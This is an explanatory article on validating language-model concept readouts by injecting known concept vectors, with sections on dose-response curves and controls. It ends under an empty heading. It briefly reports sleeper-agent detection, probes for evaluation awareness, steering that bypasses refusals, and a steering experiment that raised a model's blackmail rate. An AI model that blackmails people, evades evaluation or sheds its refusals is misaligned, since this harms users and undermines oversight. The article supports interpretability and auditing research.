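# Testing concept readouts by injecting known concepts

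## What a concept readout is and why it needs a causal test

A concept readout is a procedure that uses a neural network's internal state to estimate which concept the network is representing, or how strongly. Researchers build readouts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model's text does not always reveal what produced it. An auditor might want to know whether a model represents a statement as false while asserting it, or whether it represents its current task as a test. Nobody knows the right answer in advance in such cases, so they can't check whether the readout is correct. One way to test a readout is to put a known concept into the network and see whether the readout detects it.

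### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers at each stage are the model's activations. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

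$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the vector at a token position, the attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) term transforms each position on its own. The running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is a convenient place to observe and intervene. Anything an experimenter adds at layer 20 stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

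### Concept vectors

Much work on these vectors assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, adding the direction to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto the direction (taking their dot product) should measure how strongly the concept is present. The assumption is accurate enough to be useful for many concepts, but it fails for some. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions the days of the week as a simple case that models seem to encode in some other shape.

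A direction that researchers associate with a concept is a concept vector, and there are two common recipes for making one. Where the concept has an opposite, they collect texts at both poles, run the model on all of them, average the activations at a chosen layer and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{sad}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{happy})$$

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, leaving a contrastive direction that represents "sad rather than happy". Subtracting this direction pushes towards happy.

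Most concepts have no opposite. For these, researchers average the model's activations for one concept and subtract the average over many others. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations just before the answer began, and subtracted the mean over other words. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) used whole texts, up to 90 for each of 201 mathematical concepts. A language model wrote the texts and was told not to name the concept, but 38 percent of them named it anyway. Gangloff followed the method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* to make vectors for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey points out that it is not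 obvious what the negative of such a vector would stand for.

Either way, the vector contains every systematic difference between the sets of texts, including the ones nobody intended. If the sad texts are also shorter, part of the vector reflects length.

### Three families of readout

The most common readout is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. Researchers can also project activations onto a concept vector without training a classifier. In a 2024 case that Barez and colleagues describe, MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They computed a direction from the difference between activations for answering "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something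 dangerous?", without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Projection onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, with an area under the curve above 99 percent, where 50 percent is chance.

An even simpler method is to ask the model in ordinary words and take its answer as the readout. But the training data contain many people's descriptions of their inner lives, so a model can produce a fluent account whether or not that account depends on its activations. Lindsey argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Even a true report may not depend on the model's activations in this way. For example, a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training included that sentence.

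The newest family consists of separate readers, language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" about vectors from a target model. The prompt contains placeholder tokens. Early in the reader's computation, the program rescales each vector to match the size of the activation at its placeholder and adds it there. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no questions. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. The reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true, and descriptions sometimes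 include made-up details about the text. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, uses no trained reader and scores words by how much an activation would, on average, raise the chance of the model saying them.

### Why accuracy on labelled examples is not enough

Researchers normally test a probe on labelled examples held out from its training. On trained language models, so many probes score near the maximum that this test barely distinguishes good readouts from poor ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear probes for 164 two-way distinctions, on one model at successive points in its training. Median accuracy on the residual stream was 0.653 before the model was trained and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. At every trained checkpoint, at least 145 of the 164 probes scored 0.99 or better. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly attributed their own success to the two groups of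 activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

A probe can score highly and still fail in either of two ways. First, it may have found a correlate of the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may detect which word is present and get the category right because words and categories are correlated.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a safety-relevant probe doing this. Earlier studies had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, and had taken their success as evidence that models represent being under evaluation. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using benchmark questions and real chat prompts of matched length. It labelled 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions as evaluation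 and none of the chat prompts. Devbunova then had another model rewrite the chat prompts as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The requests still came from ordinary users, but the probe now labelled 94.5 percent of them as evaluation. Rewriting the prompts in a formal academic tone, without the multiple-choice or word-problem format, had almost no effect, so the probe was tracking the prompts' layout rather than their tone.

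Devbunova also trained a probe on data in which layout no longer predicted the label, and the error on rewritten chat prompts fell to 7.2 percent. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show what the new probe detects, because removing one correlate of the label can leave others in the data. The conversational "evaluation" examples all came from one dialogue dataset and the user requests from another, so a probe could do well by telling the sources apart.

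Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness, but it involves something closer to style in the usual sense. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that scored above 98 percent on examples like those in their training set. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63 and 92 percent of the harmless versions as malicious. Rewording those harmless requests eliminated most of the errors.

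A standard safeguard is the control task, in which researchers retrain the probe on random labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches on them from its original accuracy. This identifies probes that can memorise arbitrary labels. It doesn't identify a probe that detects a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself, because random labels are unrelated to both.

The other failure can occur even with perfect labels, because a model can carry information that nothing downstream uses, perhaps as a leftover from earlier processing. Belinkov (2021) makes this a central criticism in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. The probe is separate from the model, and its success is evidence about what the activations contain, while researchers usually want to know what the model does with them.

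*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from a vision model that counts objects in pictures. At the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors for ones from another picture no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

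In language models the split is less complete. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and broke the model's activations down into thousands of component features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but much of what the probe weighted most heavily mattered little to the answer. Finding this out took an intervention,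 because the probe's accuracy and weights would not have shown it.

### Injecting a known concept

The basic intervention is steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

People mostly steer a model to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more or less often. Injection is steering used to test a readout. The experimenter picks a concept and adds its vector. The details vary a lot between studies, but the general procedure has five steps.

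1. Choose a concept that the surrounding text gives no reason to expect, such as "ocean" in a conversation about something else.
2. Compute its concept vector at a chosen layer, by either of the two recipes.
3. Add the vector at several doses, a dose being the size of the added vector. Gangloff states it relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that 0.3 means a push three tenths as long as the activation itself. Lindsey multiplies the raw vector by a factor such as 2 or 4, which is harder to compare across models.
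4. Take the readout at each dose, and see whether it rises as the dose does. The readout has to come from a later layer or from the model's answer. A projection onto $v$ at the very spot of the injection goes up by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$ as a matter of arithmetic, whatever the model does next.
5. Compare the results with sham trials and with random vectors.

A sham trial is identical to an injection trial except that the experimenter injects nothing. It is there because a readout can be trigger-happy. A model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks about injected thoughts would have a perfect detection rate and no ability to detect anything. (The production Claude models that Lindsey tested made no such false claims in 100 sham trials.)

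A readout might respond to an injected vector only because any large push disturbs the model's computation. Injecting a random vector of the same length tests for this, because it also disturbs the model but doesn't represent any concept the experimenter chose. Rajaram and colleagues show why this comparison is useful. In a model that describes images, they found that vectors made from pictures of one class of object could shift the descriptions towards that class. Vectors made from the names of the same classes seemed an equally plausible choice, but did no better than random ones.

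The label that the experimenter attaches to the injected vector serves as the right answer in the test. A label on ordinary text describes only the text, and a model processing a paragraph about the sea may be representing shipping, holidays, or mostly the grammar of the sentence. This problem is worst for the states that auditors care about most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check their reader's claims about whether Claude believes it is being tested, because the belief is unobservable. With an injection, the experimenter knows which vector was added, where, and at what strength. The text can also be identical in injection and sham trials, so layout and phrasing, which confounded the probes for evaluation and harm, cannot explain a difference between them.

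The test still depends on how well the injected vector represents the concept. Gangloff found that the mathematical concept vectors reflected how closely concepts are related, but that word statistics from the same texts captured this at least as well. After Gangloff subtracted what the word statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected those relationships. If a vector labeled "ring" holds little more than the vocabulary of texts about rings, a readout can pass the test by responding to that vocabulary.

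Reading a concept, or finding a direction that shows when it is present, also differs from writing it, or finding a direction that makes the model produce the concept in its text. Gangloff found that the two directions were nearly at right angles for mathematical concepts. For emotions, the overlap was several times larger but still small.

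## What injecting a concept can show, and what response to expect

Suppose an experimenter injects "ocean" and the readout's score for "ocean" goes up. Whether this shows that the readout works depends on what "works" means, where in the model the experimenter took the score, and how strong the injection was.

### A causal definition of measurement

The psychology paper *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. This definition does not include correlation, which is what held-out accuracy measures. Devbunova's first probe for evaluation fails this standard because the prompt's layout caused the changes in its output.

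Injection tests the causal half of the definition, because the experimenter varies something inside the model and checks whether the score changes with it. The experimenter mostly assumes the other half, that the attribute exists, because they are varying a vector that they themselves labeled "ocean".

The definition is also fairly easy to meet. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high still counts as measuring temperature, because warming it raises the reading. A readout could likewise pass an injection test and still be badly wrong about how much of a concept is present.

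Neuroscientists have run a similar test on monkeys because neurons, too, can carry information that later stages never use (Cicmil and Krug, 2015, *Playing the electric light orchestra*). In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990), Newsome, Britten and colleagues trained monkeys to watch a cloud of dots, some of which moved together, and to report the direction with an eye movement. They studied a brain area called MT, where neighbouring neurons respond most to the same direction of motion. On a random half of trials, they passed a weak current into one cluster of these neurons. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed them towards the direction the cluster preferred. The preferred direction served as the anchor, and the trials without current served as the shams. In separate experiments, the researchers damaged MT,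 which made the monkeys three to eight times less sensitive to motion. This was evidence that the monkeys normally relied on MT, which the current alone could not have shown.

### Five claims that a positive result might support

People can read a positive injection result as support for any of these claims:

1. The readout is sensitive to the injected direction, so its score changes when the experimenter adds the vector.
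2. The readout is specific to that direction, and other concepts or random vectors don't produce the same score.
3. The direction affects the model's later computation.
4. The model uses the direction unprompted, when nobody has injected anything.
5. The readout is accurate about natural states, meaning the ones that ordinary text produces.

Injecting one vector at several doses and comparing the results with sham trials tests a readout's sensitivity. Testing its specificity requires more vectors. An experimenter might inject each of twenty concepts in turn and record all twenty scores each time. With a specific readout, the injected concept scores highest. Random vectors of the same length should not raise any of the scores much.

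Specificity is hard to establish partly because one vector can carry several attributes. An "ocean" vector may also carry "water", "holiday" and "English noun", and a readout for any of these would respond to it. The same problem arises in the motion area. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* notes that most neurons there respond selectively to binocular disparity, a cue to depth, as well as to direction. An electrode placed to stimulate neurons that prefer upward motion may therefore also stimulate a preference for near depths.

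If the readout is the model's own answer, a response to the injection means that the added vector changed the model's later computation. A separate reader, such as an activation oracle, can respond perfectly to a vector that would have had no effect on the target model's computation, so its response is evidence only about the reader.

Injection cannot show that the model uses the direction when nothing is injected, because the experimenter supplied it. Removing the direction from ordinary activations tests this more directly. Injection also cannot show that the readout is accurate on natural states. A model might represent the sea in ordinary text much more weakly than any injection that moves the readout, or along a different direction. The readout would then miss every real case despite detecting every injection. It could also detect every injection but respond to many unrelated things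 in ordinary text.

### Why the readout cannot sit at the injection site

One way to pass the test involves no model at all. Take a toy activation with three numbers, $h = (1, 2, 5)$, and a concept vector of length one, $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The projection score before injection is

$$v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0 \times 5 = 2.2$$

Adding $3v$ changes the activation to $(2.8, 4.4, 5)$ and raises the score by exactly the dose, 3, to 5.2. The score would rise by the same amount for any vector $u$ of length one, because $u \cdot (h + 3u) = u \cdot h + 3$. This test therefore can't distinguish a vector for sadness from a random vector, since both produce a perfectly straight dose-response line.

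Comparing several probes at the same spot doesn't provide evidence about specificity. A second probe, also of length one, whose cosine with $v$ is 0.5 will rise by 1.5. A table of such responses only reflects the angles between the probes, which the experimenter could have computed without running the model.

For a readout at a later site, let $w$ be its direction there. For small doses, calculus gives the change in the score:

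$$\Delta s \approx \alpha \, w \cdot Jv$$

Here $\alpha$ is the dose and $J$ is the Jacobian between the two sites, a matrix that gives how much each number at the later site changes per unit change in each number at the earlier one. If the layers in between amplify the concept and the resulting change at the later site has a large positive component along $w$, then $w \cdot Jv$ is large and positive. If injecting $v$ has no effect on the later site, $Jv = 0$ and the score does not change.

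The same product can be written as $(J^\top w) \cdot v$, so the injected vector needs to line up with $J^\top w$, the direction at the injection site to which the later score is most sensitive. It doesn't need to line up with $w$. This is one way the directions for reading and writing a concept could be almost perpendicular, as Gangloff found, without either being a mistake.

Moving a few layers up is only a partial escape from the circle, however. The residual stream carries everything forward, so at the position of the injection the Jacobian has the form $J = I + K$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $K$ collects whatever the intervening layers do in response. If the experimenter injects $v$ at layer 20 and projects onto the same $v$ at layer 25, the change is

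$$\Delta s \approx \alpha \, (1 + v \cdot Kv)$$

and the 1 is the arithmetic from the toy example, carried along unchanged. A random vector gets it too. Only the part with $K$ reflects anything the model did.

The experimenter can remove the carried-over part in several ways. They can subtract the rise that random vectors produce in their own scores, take the score at a token position where they added nothing and which the injection can reach only through attention, or use the model's answer. They can also have the steered model write some text, then take the score while a copy of the model with no injection reads it. This last method removes the carried-over vector completely, since only words pass from one run to the other, but a high score may mean only that the steered model wrote a lot about the sea.

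### When the score should rise with the dose

The first-order formula predicts that the response changes linearly with the dose, but it holds only for small doses. Most readouts that use the model's output end in probabilities, which can't keep changing linearly because they must stay between 0 and 1. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out what response curve to expect instead.

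The analysis uses a simplified language model that stores one vector for each context. A linear map turns this vector into a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The analysis assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, that each context contains tokens of only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Real language doesn't fit these assumptions, but they make the effect of steering easy to calculate.

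In this model, adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of each token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that all tokens share and that softmax cancels. $M(z)$ is the average log probability of $z$ after contexts that express the concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. The probability at dose $\alpha$ is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives

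$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha$$

where $\bar{M}_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at that dose. A token gains probability while its $M$ is above the average and loses it afterwards. And the average keeps going up, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high $M$. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and fall. The exceptions are the tokens with the very highest $M$, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout.

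Individual target tokens can lose probability at high doses, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's total probability always increases with the dose, along an S-shaped curve. Each target token has a higher $M$ than any token outside the concept, so the probability it loses mostly goes to other target tokens.

Both patterns appear in a three-token example where the logits of "devastated", "sad" and "fine" are $2a - 4$, $a$ and 2, and $a$ is the dose of a sadness vector.

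| Dose $a$ | "devastated" | "sad" | "fine" | "devastated" or "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

An experimenter who tracked only the word "sad" would find the same probability at dose 6 as with no injection, and might conclude that the readout had failed. But the total probability of the two sad words rises at every step.

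This matters for any readout that asks the model for a rating. If the question is how sad a passage is from 0 to 9, the probability of "7" should rise and then fall as the answer moves on to 8 and 9. The average rating, with each digit weighted by its probability, is a better score. In the simplified model, its slope equals the covariance between the digit and $M$, so it can't fall as long as higher digits have higher $M$. That condition has to be tested in a real model, because a sadness vector could easily favour "0" for reasons unrelated to ratings.

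Yes-or-no answers have a similar problem. Suppose the three tokens in the table are "ocean", "yes" and "no", and the experimenter has injected "ocean" and asked whether the model notices an injected thought. The raw probability of "yes" rises from 0.12 to 0.47, then falls back to 0.12. It falls at the highest dose because most of the probability has moved to "ocean", not because the model has switched to "no". As a share of "yes" and "no" alone, "yes" rises steadily, from 0.12 to 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. But this share doesn't show that the two permitted answers together have only 12 percent of the probability at dose 6, so both numbers are worth reporting.

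A rising share of "yes" answers isn't yet evidence of detection either, because the vector only has to raise the logit of "yes" more than that of "no". A vector built from unusually agreeable texts might do that after any question.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The predicted rise and fall appeared for single tokens. To measure how present a concept was in the output, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each dose and had another model judge them. Most of the curves were S-shaped. The exceptions arose because a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

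Very large doses fail for a different reason. Transformers normalise the residual stream before computing logits, which removes most of the information about its magnitude. If the experimenter adds the vector $v$ at every position and keeps raising the dose, $v$ eventually dominates the residual stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then approaches a fixed distribution that depends on $v$ and not on the prompt, so a question about injected thoughts would get the same reply as a question about the capital of France. A readout that works by asking a question therefore has an upper limit on its dose, beyond which the model no longer responds to the question.

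Injection starts to harm next-token prediction well before that limit. In the simplified model, the increase in prediction loss near zero is proportional to the square of the dose, so doubling a small dose quadruples the harm, whether the dose is positive or negative. But the concept's probability starts to change in direct proportion to the dose. This favours small doses, which begin to change the readout while doing little harm. In all eleven models, the loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at high doses.

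It is therefore reasonable to require a total or an average to change monotonically with dose, over a range that leaves the model coherent, but not to require this of a single token's probability.

### Dose units, potency and maximum effect

Even a dose stated relative to the typical activation length, as in Gangloff's study, is hard to carry over to another setting, because that length varies between layers and between models. *Genesis Steering* (2026), for example, states its doses on a scale anchored at one layer, block 13, but adds the vectors at block 16. It converts each dose by multiplying it by the ratio of the median activation lengths at the two blocks, which was 1.36 in one 8-billion-parameter model and 1.14 in another. A nominal dose of 10 was therefore 13.6 in the first model and 11.4 in the second.

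The best unit for an injection's strength might be one taken from ordinary input. Newsome and colleagues found that the current was equivalent to 7.7 percent more dots moving together in one experiment and 20.1 percent more in another. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) makes a similar comparison in language models, between injections and real text meant to induce gratitude or a feeling of lacking control in simulated people. In both cases, a check on the induced state moved steadily with the dose. The dose called "Low" had a weaker effect than the real text for gratitude but a stronger one for lack of control, so the same label covered quite different amounts when measured against text. At the highest dose, only 72 to 77 percent of the answers were in a usable format. The top of each curve describes only those answers, which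 may well come from the runs that the injection disturbed least.

Even with good units, a dose-response curve has at least two properties that one measurement can't separate. Pharmacologists call the dose that produces half the maximum effect the EC50, and a drug with a low EC50 is potent. The maximum effect is a different quantity, which they call efficacy. Imagine two readouts whose responses follow

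$$\text{response} = \text{maximum} \times \frac{\text{dose}}{\text{dose} + \text{EC50}}$$

Readout A has a maximum response of 1 and an EC50 of 4. Readout B has a maximum response of 0.5 and an EC50 of 1. At dose 1, A's response is 0.20 and B's is 0.25, so B looks more sensitive. At dose 16, A's response is 0.80 and B's is 0.47. Testing only at dose 2 would show no difference, since both responses are 0.33.

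Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering when the same model worked as a tool-using agent. Earlier work had summarised this comparison as a ratio of the two effects at one dose. Pinto varied the dose and found that, in all five cases where the ratio could be scored, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The fitted maximum effects in the chat and agent settings were nearly the same, and the main difference was in the EC50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect.

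Pinto also shows how to compare EC50s between models that use different scales. The ratio of two doses, unlike the difference, doesn't depend on the units. In Gemma-3-12B the EC50 fell from about 2,320 in chat to 1,434 in the agent setting, and in one test on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. In both, the agent EC50 was about 62 percent of the chat EC50.

One of Pinto's excluded cases shows the risk of fitting a smooth curve to the whole dose range. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to about zero at dose 43, where its output had become incoherent. The fitted curve followed this collapse as the main trend, which put the midpoint at 37. That made the model look much less sensitive as an agent than in chat, where the midpoint was about 17. But the response first crossed one half at a lower dose in the agent setting than in chat, which suggests the model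 was more sensitive as an agent.

### Whether ordinary input ever produces an injected state

Someone who wants to use the readout on ordinary text will also want to know whether injected states resemble ordinary ones. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, for a typical trained model, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation from any real prompt is zero. Intuitively, there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them almost surely gives a point that no prompt produces. An experimenter could choose a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's activation at one token position, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next.

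The theorem is a weaker objection to injection tests than it sounds, because it concerns only whether a steered state exactly equals a natural one. Two paraphrases of a sentence also have different activations, but that doesn't make a readout tested on one useless on the other. Injection tests need the steered state to be close to natural ones in the respects that later layers respond to, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

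Their experiments are more informative on this point, though they cover only models with one billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations, because the nearest natural activation was still far away. When the researchers took the nearest tokens anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high doses. So the steered state looked like the original prompt plus something foreign, rather than a different prompt.

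The researchers also tried to use text to reach the same internal state that steering produces. Steering along a refusal direction can make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and so can filling the prompt with dozens of examples of such requests being answered. As they added examples, the model answered more harmful requests, but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so the two methods produced the same behavior through different internal states.

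*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or "pernicious". It is harmless if, for example, the unnatural part lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if that part activates hidden pathways that ordinary inputs don't. A readout that responds to an injection through such a pathway would pass the test but give an auditor no information about ordinary text.

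It is hard to tell whether a readout responds to an injected concept for the right reason or because the injection opened an unnatural pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases for testing a method that tries to tell them apart. Measuring how far an activation is from its natural state isn't enough, because harmless and harmful departures can be equally large. Injecting random vectors of the same length helps a little. If the readout doesn't respond to them, an unnatural state alone is not enough to trigger it, but the concept vector could still open an unnatural pathway that the random vectors don't. Injecting the concept at low strength, or at a strength matched to the effect of real text, reduces this risk.

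### Whether the response picks out one direction

Suppose the readout responds strongly, at a modest dose, and random vectors do nothing. It would be natural to say that the experimenter has found the model's direction for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't support this. Their argument uses the Jacobian from the injection site to the output logits. If some vector $n$ satisfies $Jn = 0$, then

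$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

and to first order $v + n$ has exactly the same effect as $v$. Any multiple of $n$ would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

Vectors with the same downstream effect as $v$ need not be similar to it. In the toy example, if the later layers ignore the third number of the activation, $(0.6, 0.8, 7)$ has the same downstream effect as $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, although their cosine is only 0.14. A test with one readout is even less discriminating than a comparison of all the logits, because it measures only the number $w \cdot Jv$. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, the vectors that share any given value of that number fill a 4,095-dimensional space.

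Venkatesh and Kurapath support the algebra with experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using vectors for five traits such as formality and politeness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and had classifiers score the resulting text. The scores changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared steering vectors made with two different methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

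The experiments show less than the algebra does, and the proof holds only where the linear approximation holds. To estimate how many directions have no effect on later layers, the researchers counted the directions in which activations vary little, which made up about 94 percent of the space in Llama. But a direction in which activations vary little could still have a large effect when someone pushes along it, and that would be the pernicious case.

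Their own logit measurements suggest that something like this is happening. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token logits 54 to 105 percent as much as the steering vector did. The classifiers, which checked the finished text for one trait, didn't detect these changes. A more sensitive readout might have distinguished the vectors, so how precisely behaviour can identify the direction depends partly on how much of the behaviour the experimenter measures.

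When researchers make a concept vector by subtracting an average over other words, as Lindsey did, the vector depends on which words they chose. Changing the list shifts every concept's vector by the same amount, the difference between the two averages. A readout might therefore respond to a component that all these vectors share rather than to the concept. Vectors for other concepts made with the same list are a stricter control for this than random vectors, which lack the shared component.

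## Steering along a concept direction and judging the text

The most common way to validate a probe is to steer along the direction it reads and check whether the model's text expresses more of the concept. For a "sycophancy" direction, a researcher adds the vector while the model answers questions, and a grader who doesn't know the steering strength scores the answers for flattery. If the scores rise, the researcher concludes that the direction represents sycophancy and that projecting activations onto it measures sycophancy. Gangloff suggests that this reasoning relies on an intuition about people, who show that they understand a concept by using it. But the test checks only whether adding the vector changes the text, not whether projecting activations onto it measures sycophancy.

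### The procedure

Much recent work follows the recipe that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this recipe on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in *Persona Dosing*. Each model answered a set of questions under instructions to display a trait, and again under contrasting instructions. The contrast between the two sets of answers gave a direction for the trait. The researchers then added this direction at one layer, at 13 doses including zero, and sampled ten answers to each of 20 evaluation questions at every dose.

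Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence. It received only the question and the answer, so it couldn't take the dose into account. Each grade was an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

The coherence grade is needed because a model steered at too high a dose can produce gibberish full of trait words. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind human raters all agreed that steering between joy and anger had shifted the emotional tone as intended, but while the joyful text was fluent, the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. Jin and colleagues therefore counted only doses at which mean coherence was at least 75. Their coherence grade measures whether an answer is intelligible, so an answer that is fluent but false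 still passes.

When researchers have checked model judges, the judges have agreed fairly well with one another and with people. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores from judges from three organisations all rose steadily with the dose for ten personality poles. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) had two judges grade the same steered answers for three traits and got matching trends. Judges can share a bias, so a comparison with people is more informative. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) had people blindly rate 100 outputs from each of four models for coherence. The correlation with a model judge's ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. This supports the judge's grades for coherence, though not its grades for any particular concept.

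### Persona vectors and emotion vectors

Persona vectors often pass the test. The table shows the highest average trait score Jin and colleagues reached with a vector while coherence stayed above the limit.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |

These are levels rather than increases, and some of the models may have scored well above zero for hallucination before any steering.

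The "evil" vectors mostly failed, even though the models could write coherent evil text. Jin and colleagues also trained a small network that uses a description of the trait to compute a different change for each activation. Under the same coherence limit, this network raised the "evil" scores to 43.0, 71.5 and 68.9. A researcher who judged the "evil" vector by steering alone might therefore have rejected it as a readout, although the test showed only that adding this fixed vector was a poor way to produce the trait.

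Emotion vectors can change what a model does as well as how its text sounds. In the study of Claude by Sofroniew and colleagues, as Gangloff reports it, steering with emotion vectors had large effects at a strength of only 0.05 times the typical activation length. In one scenario, steering raised the model's blackmail rate from 22 to 72 percent. A judge that mistook emotional vocabulary for emotion could not produce this increase. But many changes inside a model could make blackmail more likely, so the increase is stronger evidence that the direction affects behaviour than that its emotional label is correct.

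Checking a vector's label also requires measuring its effect on other emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) measured how injecting an emotion vector changed the probability of naming that emotion and, separately, of naming five others. The vectors selectively affected the injected emotion. Random vectors of the same length and vectors at right angles to the emotion directions did not have this effect.

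### Comparison with random vectors

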